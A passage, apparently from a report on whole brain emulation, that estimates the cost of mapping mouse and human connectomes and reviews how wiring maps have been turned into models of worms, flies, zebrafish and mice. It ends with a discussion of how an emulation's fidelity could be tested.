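| Worm, 1986 | About $5 million | $16,000 | $1.4 quadrillion |
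| Larval zebrafish, recent projects | | $100 | $8.6 trillion |
| Mouse, 2023 estimate: imaging | $200–300 million | $3–4 | $250–370 billion |
| Mouse, 2023 estimate: aligning images and tracing | $800 million | $11 | $1 trillion |
| Mouse, 2023 estimate: proofreading | $7–21 billion | $100–300 | $9–26 trillion |
| Mouse, recent claim | $100 million | $1.40 | $120 billion |

The worm and zebrafish prices come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The 2023 estimate comes from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, and Asimov Press gives its figures for imaging and proofreading. The cost of alignment and automatic tracing, $400 million a year for two years, comes from *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), which adapts the Wellcome figures for E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops mapping methods.

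The figures in the last column may be too low. Imaging costs depend on the volume of tissue, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain but only about 1,200 times as many neurons. Scaling by volume would double the figures based on mice, raising the cheapest to about $240 billion.

In the Wellcome estimate, most of the cost of mapping a mouse brain comes from proofreading, which removes errors from the map. Without it, the map would be full of errors but would cost about $1 billion instead of $8 billion to $22 billion. Payne says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, which is right for the top of that range, but the share is closer to 87% at the bottom. If the costs of human scanning were divided the same way, a sponsor would have a strong reason to accept a flawed scan first and pay for corrections later.

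Proofreading is expensive because people do it. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour for a mouse brain at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, or nearly three hours per neuron. A complete female fruit fly brain took 287 researchers and many volunteers an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. That is less than half an hour for each of its roughly 140,000 neurons. A mouse neuron therefore takes about six times as much work as a fly neuron, and a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons.

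### What has made cheaper maps plausible

Asimov Press says that a full map of a mouse brain could be made in about five years for $100 million, thanks to three advances: expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, a Google AI system that helps with proofreading.

The best demonstration of expansion microscopy for mapping the brain's wiring is a method called LICONN. It expands mouse brain tissue 16-fold, images it with an ordinary light microscope and traces the neurons about as accurately as electron microscopy allows. The tissue sample measured just under a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and took 6.5 hours to image. A mouse brain is about half a million times larger, so a single microscope would need nearly 400 years at that speed. Faster microscopes exist, but they capture less detail, so the tissue would have to be expanded further or stained better.

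A protein barcode is a label that distinguishes a neuron from its neighbours. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for a set of harmless proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. E11 Bio (2025) uses 18 proteins in its method, PRISM, which gives 262,143 (2^18 − 1) combinations. To read the barcodes, technicians wash the tissue with antibodies that stick to particular proteins, photograph it, rinse it and repeat. If an axon disappears at a damaged slice and a fragment with the same barcode appears on the other side, software can join them without following the axon through the gap.

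*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* reports that PRISM improved automatic tracing of barcoded neurons eightfold in a piece of mouse hippocampus and reconnected fibres across breaks of hundreds of micrometres. The sample was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. In a whole mouse brain, around 270 neurons would share each barcode on average, so the software would also need to use their shapes and positions. Using more proteins would make shared barcodes rarer. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million of a human brain's 80 billion or so neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they synapse with.

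Delivering the barcodes is a bigger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that, when injected into the blood, reaches 5 to 20% of the brain's cells, but barcoding a whole brain would require reaching nearly all the neurons. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. This method could not barcode a brain that had already been preserved.

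PATHFINDER works on ordinary electron microscope images. It generates many ways to assemble fragments into neurons, and a separate model then identifies the plausible shapes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it made proofreading 84 times as fast on one set of high-quality images of mouse tissue. They add that this speedup would transform the economics of mapping if other groups confirm it on other data. Collins and colleagues report that an earlier program, RoboEM, matched the error rate of human annotators in a test at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

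Asimov Press puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this is how much tissue one person can proofread in an hour with its help, a mouse brain would still take 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, that would cost $74 million, leaving little of a $100 million budget for anything else. At the $35 to $105 an hour implied by the Wellcome figures, proofreading alone would cost $260 million to $780 million. PATHFINDER alone could therefore bring the cost of a mouse map down to $100 million only if labour stayed very cheap. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or $180 billion at $10 an hour, so a human map would need much more automation.

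Payne expects PRISM to avoid most of that labour and to cut the total cost of a mouse map at least 100-fold by about 2029, with later maps costing perhaps $10 million each. These are a developer's forecasts for its own method, and they depend on the mapped volume growing about tenfold every year. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) still describes proofreading as the step that limits the speed of the whole process. It releases more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps for training better software.

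Current projects are far from mapping a whole mouse brain. A group led by Jeff Lichtman at Harvard received $33 million to begin with 10 cubic millimetres in and around the hippocampus, according to Global Neurology Academy's *Human Brain Seems Impossible to Map. What If We Started With Mice?*. At the same price per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain would cost $1.65 billion, although part of the grant pays for developing methods that later projects could reuse. In 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus finished mapping a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*). Fully proofread maps exist for brains of about 150,000 neurons, and the claims about cheap mouse maps extrapolate from these and from small pieces of mammalian tissue.

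### What a perfect wiring map would leave out

Even an error-free map from an electron microscope would lack much of what an emulation needs. The images show the shapes of cells and where they touch, but very little chemistry. They don't directly show how strongly a synapse acts on its target, which receptors it uses, or which ion channels a neuron has and where. Nor do they show which genes each cell was using or how much of each neuromodulator was present. Gap junctions, which carry current directly between cells, are only about 2 nanometres wide and hard to find in most of these images.

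Whoever builds the emulation must estimate these properties from shape or from measurements of other brains. Nobody yet knows the smallest set of molecules enough to predict how a synapse behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out by recording from living neurons and then measuring the receptors in the same cells after death.

Expansion microscopy can capture some of the chemistry because antibodies can reach the swollen tissue. LICONN labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and one that marks gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glial cell. PRISM imaged five molecular markers besides its 18 barcode proteins. Other groups have reached about 20 proteins in expanded tissue, though only in small samples. A neuron has thousands of kinds of protein, so a whole-brain scan would have to target the few that matter most.

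### Why a scan limits later improvement

Scanning destroys the brain, so makers can later improve an emulation only with the information they kept. Tracing errors are the easiest to repair. If the original images still exist, better software can trace them again, and an emulation of someone scanned decades earlier could gain connections that the first version lacked.

If a slice is lost or a receptor is left unlabelled, later researchers can only infer what was there. This can sometimes work well. LICONN's developers trained a model to predict where certain synaptic proteins lay from the shape of the tissue alone, and it was highly accurate on images outside its training data. But a model of this kind fills in what is usual for a synapse of that shape. If a person's synapses differ from the usual in ways that don't affect their shape, the emulation will be wrong, and this could make it more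 like a typical human than like the person scanned.

Image processing already fills in some gaps. For the male fly, the team cut the tissue into blocks, which left small gaps when software rejoined them. Michal Januszewski of Google told Ars Technica that a generative model was used to "make the tissue look as if the seams were not there", as quoted in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. This helps the software follow neurons from block to block, but it cannot restore a synapse that the cut destroyed.

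The limit also depends on how much of the raw data people can afford to keep. Collins and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 prices, disks to store images of a mouse brain (86,000 terabytes) would cost about $0.94 million, and disks for a human brain (206 million terabytes) would cost $2.26 billion. Payne puts the cost of storing one mouse's raw images in the cloud at more than $1 billion. Part of the difference comes from image size, since the Wellcome plan involves about 500,000 terabytes. But disks for that much data would cost only about $5.5 million at the same price per terabyte, so most of the gap probably comes from renting storage rather than buying it.

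Payne proposes compressing the images as they arrive and keeping a smaller summary. Collins and colleagues cite a method that shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making tracing noticeably worse. But tracing uses only part of what the images contain, and a later model might need details that the compression removed. Zanichelli and colleagues think the first whole-brain projects should keep enough raw data to show structures inside cells, such as the vesicles that hold neurotransmitter, because nobody knows which details an emulation requires.

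Stored tissue could be scanned again with new labels, but only some methods preserve it. Technicians can store slices on tape or silicon wafers and later stain and photograph them again. Some electron microscopes, however, shave or burn away each layer to expose the next. The fastest light-sheet method in the comparison by Collins and colleagues also dissolves each layer of gel after photographing it. Neither their comparison nor Payne's breakdown includes a price for storing tissue. Imaging a mouse brain again would cost $200 million to $300 million at the Wellcome rates.

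Recording more molecules the first time would be safer, but each extra round of staining and imaging adds about as much time and cost as the one before. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that scanning a human brain would cost roughly $100 billion by electron microscopy and roughly $4 billion for one round of optimised expansion microscopy. The $4 billion figure assumes a combination of microscope and sample preparation that nobody has built. If each round captured four to six targets, PRISM's 23 targets would take four to six rounds and cost $16 billion to $24 billion.

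Extra rounds of imaging add little to the cost of a project that pays people to proofread. Imaging makes up less than 4% of the Wellcome estimate, so five rounds would add at most $1.2 billion to a mouse map that costs $8 billion or more. Once software does most of the proofreading, however, imaging becomes the main cost, and a sponsor could save the most money by recording fewer molecules. Cheaper proofreading would therefore leave fewer of the errors that can be fixed later, but it would also give sponsors more reason to omit molecular data that nobody can recover.

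Scanning animal brains first could show which information is worth paying for. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* recommends scanning at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, before any human brain, to check that the scan captures enough to build a working model. If later mouse maps cost $10 million each, as Payne hopes, a hundred would cost $1 billion, a quarter of the estimate for one round of imaging a human brain.

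## Turning a wiring map into a working model: results from worms, flies and mice

Biologists published the first wiring map of a whole nervous system in 1986, for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Forty years later, nobody has turned it into an emulation that the field accepts, so a complete scan is not enough. An emulation also needs information that the images leave out, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. The only attempts at emulation so far are models of worms, fish, flies and mice, which give some idea of what a first human attempt would get right.

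### The worm: a complete map and no emulation

The worm has 302 neurons. The 1986 map of its wiring, pieced together from five animals, contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions. OpenWorm, an open-science project begun in 2011, used the map to build a simulated worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values from similar channels in other species. Signals pass from the simulated neurons to a simulated body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot react to what it touches or smells. It can crawl but, unlike real worms, it cannot yet follow a scent, find a comfortable temperature or learn.

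Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton University tested how much of the worm's neural activity its wiring can explain (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They bred worms whose neurons they could activate with light and whose neural activity showed up as changes in fluorescence. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the measured pairs (6%), activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

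The team then ran the same experiment in a simulation based on the wiring map. They took the strength of each connection from the map, inferred from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. They scored the simulation with a common measure of fit:

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² ÷ Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and assuming the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. Pairs with a strong predicted response did tend to respond more strongly in real worms, so the wiring was informative, but it predicted the size of individual responses poorly.

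Wrong guesses about the synapses could have caused the mismatch, so Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their measurements, without adding new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor, which suggested that some signals were bypassing the wiring. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with the right receptor. In worms with a mutation that disrupts this release, the measured signals matched the wiring somewhat better. In normal worms, some neuropeptide signals took effect in under a second, often between neurons with no direct connection.

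Neuropeptides can even reverse the apparent sign of a connection. A neuron called AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases peptides. A modeller who knew only about the glutamate would wrongly model this connection as inhibitory.

Missing pathways may not explain the whole mismatch. The worms were immobilised and less active than ordinary ones, and the same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age. A simulation based on a standard map may therefore be wrong about a particular worm even if its rules are right.

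Later modellers have relied more on recordings. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model described by Zanichelli and colleagues, represents 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. Its makers checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings and set the properties of the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those recorded in real worms. BAAIWorm's simulated body, unlike OpenWorm's, sends sensory signals back to the neurons, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real worm does. This is progress, but the model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour. Its match to the recordings is also weak evidence that the synapses are right, because the team adjusted them to produce it.

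Stimulating a model is a harder test, since it shows which neurons drive which others. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a smaller model of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Activating the simulated neurons one at a time produced a map of responses that can be compared directly with the one by Randi and colleagues. Without stimulation, the network settled into a state in which the neurons for forward movement were more active than those for reversing. Another group had independently found the same forward bias in the worm's network.

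Another approach ignores the wiring and trains an artificial neural network to continue a recording of neural activity. A team led by Quilee Simeon did this with data from 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, based on how quickly errors fell with more data, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because nothing in it would correspond to the worm's synapses.

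The worm may be unusually hard to model from its wiring because most of its neurons respond in a graded way instead of firing spikes, and it relies heavily on signals outside the synapses. But Randi and colleagues point out that the molecular machinery for such signals is found throughout mammals too. Nobody knows how much a human emulation would lose by leaving these signals out.

### The fly: predictions from wiring and one tuned number

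Models of the fruit fly have done much better with far less tuning. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a map of one adult female's brain with more than 50 million synapses. The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each. Software had already estimated from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and the team used those estimates to classify each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, taken from earlier studies of flies.

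Each neuron follows two equations, where v is its voltage and g is the input it is currently receiving:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Voltages are in millivolts and times in milliseconds. Without input, v drifts back to its resting value of −52. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, the input g to each of its targets rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them if the neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. Solving the equations shows that a resting neuron would fire if signals arrived at about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

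The team tuned only the value of 0.275, choosing it so that a motor neuron called MN9 reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model's other predictions about feeding and grooming came from the map, the neurotransmitter estimates and the standard cell properties.

To check that the wiring mattered, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled strengths. A big network with roughly the right statistics therefore isn't enough to produce the response. The control favours the real map a little, because the team had tuned the model to make MN9 respond with the real wiring.

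#### How well the predictions held up

In the largest experiment, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and recorded whether the flies extended their proboscis. They compared the results with the model's predictions for each type firing 50 times per second.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
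| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 of the types actually trigger proboscis extension, so a model that always predicted "no extension" would have been right 87% of the time. More impressively, the model identified 10 of those 14 types and wrongly predicted extension for only one other.

Across all the experiments, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with what the team observed in flies. Without the 106 results in the table, the figure is 84%. The remaining tests were often more demanding. For example, Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which neurons a fly needs to extend its proboscis to water, then silenced eleven neuron types to check. The model was right about five of the six types it had identified as necessary and four of the five it had not.

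The model also led to discoveries that nobody could have made by counting synapses on the map. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to food with a little salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. The team activated them in real flies and saw the same effect. The model also predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna would not activate a grooming neuron, despite making 78 synapses onto it, and recordings confirmed this.

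#### Where the model fails

Some of the model's mistakes arise because no neuron in the simulation fires until something stimulates it. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model misses any behaviour that depends on quieting a neuron that is normally active. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the model was wrong about a neuron called Phantom, which appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron. That would lift the inhibition on the neurons that extend the proboscis.

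The model also failed to predict the importance of a neuron called Usnea. The team suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides, so they blocked a gene that neurons need to make them. This had the same effect on the flies' feeding as silencing Usnea. As in the worm, neuropeptides seem to account for effects that can't be predicted from the wiring alone.

To test their model's assumptions, Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% weaker or 30% stronger, adjusting the sensory input to compensate. The model's accuracy fell only from 91% to 85% or 88%. When they treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, false positives in the proboscis experiment rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. For these simple reflexes, rough estimates of synaptic strength are good enough as long as the model has the right synapses exciting and inhibiting. This is encouraging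 for emulation, but reflexes may be unusually tolerant of errors in synaptic strength. A memory stored as small differences in strength between synapses could be much more sensitive to them.

Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's absolute firing rates, so they look at broad differences between conditions. They ran the model for one simulated second at a time. The model therefore falls short of even a functional emulation on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, which would have to reproduce a good range of the brain's ordinary activity. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their natural resting levels.

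### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed its head, turned towards a smell, and extended its proboscis to eat. The company presented the fly as an upload. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model was based on Shiu and colleagues' model and that only the link to a body was new. Philip Shiu is now Eon's chief engineer and also co-authored the report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

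An article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант traces each part of the demonstration to its origin.

| Part | Origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | FlyWire map | Images of one fly's brain |
| Neuron activity | Model by Shiu and colleagues | Synapse counts, predicted neurotransmitters and uniform cell properties |
| Vision | A 2024 model of the fly's visual system | Partial wiring maps, with other values set by training |
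| Body | NeuroMechFly, an open-source model | X-ray scans of a fly's anatomy |
| Physics | MuJoCo, a general-purpose simulator | Mechanics, with no data from flies |
| Link between neurons and joints | Eon | Engineers' design and some training |

Eon's own contribution was to connect the simulated neurons and body in a feedback loop. The body's senses stimulate the neurons, the neurons' activity moves the joints, and the movement changes what the body senses next. But nobody has measured how the firing of a fly's motor neurons translates into forces at its joints, so Eon had to invent that step.

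The gap is even wider for walking. FlyWire covers only the brain, and the motor neurons for the legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Shiu and colleagues chose to study feeding partly because its whole circuit, from taste neurons to motor neurons, lies within the map. Eon's engineers therefore had to add much more for walking than for eating, so the eating is better evidence that the brain model works.

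Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works like a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier simulated fly that walked and flew realistically without a wiring map, controlled by an artificial neural network trained to imitate real flies.

Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington built a deliberately absurd model, which they called a digital sphinx. They connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained a small network to translate between the two. The fly walked with realistic joint movements and well-coordinated legs, even though a real fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The worm's wiring served only as a complicated source of signals for the trained network. Brunton's group proposes that a model should count as an emulation only if its parts keep their biological meaning.

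Eon's fly is less arbitrary than the sphinx, because its brain and body belong to the same species and the brain model's predictions about feeding have held up in tests on living flies. Eon could measure how much the brain model contributes by shuffling its wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, while keeping the link to the body unchanged, and seeing which behaviours disappear. If the fly still walked normally, the wiring map would be contributing little to its walking.

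The company's announcements also cited 95% accuracy. Троицкий вариант notes that this figure does not appear in the 2024 paper. It may come from the proboscis experiment, where 101 of 106 predictions were correct. Either way, it measures performance on one kind of test of the feeding circuit, not how closely the embodied fly behaves like a real one. As of October 2026, Eon had published technical notes and videos on the embodied fly but no peer-reviewed paper. It plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its March announcement.

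A newer map could replace some of what Eon had to invent. The male fly map that Januszewski and Jain announced in September 2026 covers the brain and nerve cord of a single animal, with about 166,700 neurons. A programmer can use it to follow signals from the eyes or antennae to the motor neurons of the legs. The map still lacks muscles, but a walking model built on it would rely far less on a trained link. Researchers could also check whether the predictions by Shiu and colleagues hold with a second fly's wiring.

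### Filling the gaps by training and recording

Uniform cell properties worked well for feeding, but other circuits may need more realistic values. One way to find them is to train a model on a task that the real circuit performs. In 2024, a team led by Janne Lappalainen did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. They combined partial wiring maps into a model of about 45,000 neurons, arranged in 721 repeating columns like those behind a fly's eye. The map determined which neurons connected and by how many synapses, and gene activity indicated which connections were inhibitory. Training could adjust the remaining 734 values, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds.

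The team showed the model frames from an animated film and adjusted the free values until it could estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point. Although they did not train it on recordings from flies, individual neurons in the model came to behave like their real counterparts. Some responded only to light getting brighter, others only to light getting darker, and the T4 and T5 cells responded to movement in particular directions. Троицкий вариант reports that the model agreed with about 25 independent studies. When the team altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses, performance dropped sharply.

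This success depended on two advantages. The circuit repeats, so one set of values for each cell type could serve all 721 columns. The team also already knew what the circuit was for, so they could write down a training task for it. Nobody could do that for the part of a person's brain that stores their memories of school.

Models can also be fitted to behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Benjamin Cowley's group, who silenced 23 types of visual neuron, one type at a time, in male flies courting females. They trained an artificial network to predict how the males moved and sang, switching off the unit that corresponded to each silenced type. The model's units had a correlation of only 35% with recordings from the real neurons. That is notable for a model trained without neural data, but it also shows that a model can predict behaviour without closely matching the neural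 activity behind it.

#### Why wiring can leave activity undetermined

A toy example shows why unmeasured cell properties matter so much. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and after each round trip the activity r becomes

r(next) = a × w × r

where w is the strength of the connection and a is how sensitive the cells are. If the map shows that w is 0.5 but a is unknown, the model could behave in completely different ways. With a = 1.9, the activity shrinks by 5% on each round trip and falls to 8% of its starting value after 50 of them. With a = 2.1, it grows by 5% each time and is more than 11 times its starting value after 50. A difference of about a tenth in something the scan did not record determines whether the signal dies out or takes over. But anyone who could record r just twice would know a.

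Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the same problem in larger networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They used one artificial network, the "teacher", to stand in for a real brain. They then trained a second network, the "student", which had the same connections but unknown cell properties, to reproduce what the teacher did. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. When they also fitted the student to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons could also match.

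This is good news for emulation, because researchers may not have to record every neuron. But the student was the same kind of network as the teacher and had a perfect copy of its connections. In the worm experiments, Randi and colleagues could not get a good match even by refitting every connection, because some signals did not travel along the wiring. Researchers can use recordings to estimate the properties a model includes, but not to make up for a property it leaves out.

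Zanichelli and colleagues add that passively recording a brain often isn't enough to identify a unique set of values, so researchers also need to stimulate neurons and measure the effects. Testing every pair of a fly's 140,000 neurons would be infeasible, but only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse. A team led by Dean Pospisil therefore proposes using the wiring map to choose which pairs to test, which would reduce the number about 10,000-fold. This saving disappears where neurons influence each other without synapses.

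Researchers can combine these approaches in a vertebrate, the larval zebrafish. It has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so they can record most of its brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simple model of about 3,000 neurons from one fish's brainstem, built from their wiring. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. Another team has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours and is mapping the same fish's wiring. Once the map is finished, modellers can test whether a fish's wiring predicts its own activity.

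### The mouse: good fits to parts of the cortex

Modellers have no complete map of the mouse brain, so they have worked on pieces of cortex and estimated much of the wiring statistically. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland developed this approach with rats. Its largest recent model covers 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The project placed computer-generated neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the totals looked right. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living rat. Critics quoted by Zanichelli and colleagues objected that the wiring is realistic only "in the statistical sense", and that many different combinations of settings could produce similar activity.

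The Allen Institute took more of its data from the circuit it was modelling, the mouse's primary visual cortex. In 2020, a team led by Yazan Billeh simulated about 52,000 neurons in detail and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones to prevent unrealistic activity at the edges of the detailed region. They could use any film as input by converting it into the signals that the visual cortex normally receives. They adjusted the connections, layer by layer, until the neurons fired at rates like those recorded in live mice.

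The team then compared how real and simulated neurons responded to moving stripes, including how selectively each type responded to a particular direction. They varied the simulated circuit to see which versions best matched the real responses, and used the results to predict several rules for how neurons in the visual cortex connect. Other researchers later confirmed some of these rules experimentally.

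A 2023 follow-up study led by Atle Rimehaug found that the model did not match real mice in the pattern of electrical current flowing into and out of neurons across the depth of the cortex. Rimehaug's team improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback connections. The original model had produced roughly the right firing even though its connections were partly wrong. Tests of firing rates would not reveal the same kind of fault in a human emulation, and it might only show up when the emulation met an unfamiliar situation.

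The most accurate predictions come from models that don't use a wiring map. A team led by Eric Wang trained an artificial network to predict how each recorded neuron would respond as mice watched natural films. They used 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons, along with measurements of where the mice looked and how fast they ran. One large part of the network was the same for all the mice, and smaller parts adapted it to each mouse. After training the shared part on eight mice, the team could model a new mouse by training only the smaller parts, and this worked better than training a whole network from scratch. The model also predicted responses to new kinds of image and reproduced the neurons' preferences for particular orientations and positions.

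Like Simeon's worm model, Wang's is a simulation rather than an emulation, and it covers only vision and only the neurons the team recorded. But it gives some support to the idea that much of the set-up work needs to be done only once, which would leave much less data to collect from each new individual.

Recording an individual's brain activity is harder in a mammal. Microscopes can pick out single neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, and even the largest recordings, of about a million neurons, cover little more than 1% of the brain's neurons. Recordings from people come from tiny areas during medical treatment. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning rules that relate structure to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and using those rules to infer activity from scans of mammalian brains. No one has yet shown that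 rules learned in a fly also hold in a mouse.

### Individuality and learning

The fly model's success depended on how similar flies are. Its wiring came from one female, but Shiu and colleagues tested its predictions on many other flies, so the 91% that held up are about flies in general. This is the kind of result to hope for from a species-generic emulation, though so far it covers only feeding and grooming.

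Testing whether a model reproduces an individual fly's behavior would take a different experiment. Even genetically identical flies differ in their habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right that lasts for days. A team could record one fly's turns, scan its brain, and check whether a model of that fly matched its turns more often than models of its siblings did. None of the models described above has passed a test like this. Giving every cell the same properties would make the test harder to pass, because the model would lack any individual traits that depend on differences between cells.

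Even with plenty of recordings, training a model on one animal does not always help it predict another. The team that recorded 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish also trained a network to predict the fish's activity from video of its brain. Training the network first on two other fish did not improve its predictions. Wang's success with mice suggests that this kind of transfer is possible with the right design, and a single failed attempt on a new dataset is only weak evidence against it.

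Learning is a bigger gap. A male fly learns to court less after a female rejects him, but the connections in the model by Shiu and colleagues never change. A scan shows at best a synapse's strength at one moment, and a modeller also needs the rule by which experience changes it. The model also lacks hunger, thirst and sleep, which alter how a real fly responds to the same taste. A human emulation with these limits might flinch or swallow correctly, but it would form no lasting memories.

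Researchers can add much of what the fly model lacks without rescanning the original fly. They could measure typical resting activity, receptors and neuropeptides for each type of neuron in other flies, and add the results to the model. Shiu and colleagues expect better data on neurotransmitters, receptors and cell shapes to improve its accuracy. But values averaged over other flies can only make it a better model of a typical fly, not of the one that was scanned.

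## How fidelity is tested, and whether small errors matter

Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even an emulation built from a flawless scan could not repeat the original's activity exactly. Anyone testing an emulation therefore has to decide how much its activity may differ from the original's.

### How close a copy can be

Sandberg and Bostrom build two tolerances into their formal definition. If x is the state of the brain and X is the state of the model, then

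X(0) = x(0) + ε2,  |x(t) − X(t)| < ε1

The model may start with a small error, ε2, such as one from the scan. It must then stay within ε1 of the brain at every moment.

A chaotic system can't meet this condition for long. Suppose the difference between brain and model starts at a millionth of the size of the brain's normal activity and doubles every 10 milliseconds. After 20 doublings, or a fifth of a second, the difference is as large as the activity itself. A scan a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only a tenth of a second.

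Recordings from rats suggest that the cortex amplifies small differences. London, Roth and colleagues estimated in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010) that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. They argue that this amplification creates too much noise for the brain to rely on exact spike times, except when very large, sudden inputs override the noise, and they rarely saw such inputs. The cortex therefore probably uses mainly a rate code, in which the number of spikes matters more than their exact timing. If so, an emulation could get the timing of most spikes wrong and still process information much as the original did.

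Some model networks behave this way. In the network in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow deterministic rules, yet their spikes come at different times on every trial and look almost random. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a network that represents a stimulus stably even though its spiking varies a lot.

Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, under which a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, suits systems like these. A tester could apply it by comparing two differences:

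difference between emulation and original ≤ difference between two runs of the original

The tester would have to measure something that stays fairly stable from run to run, such as firing rates. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes other candidates, including a system's responses to interventions and its attractors, which are patterns of activity that it tends to settle into and return to after a small disturbance.

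The amount of error an emulation can tolerate differs from one part of the brain to another. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in windows lasting only milliseconds after a touch, and the response often varied as little as is theoretically possible. An emulation that got the timing of these spikes wrong would make the sense of touch less precise. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* notes that researchers still disagree about whether spike counts or spike times carry the information.

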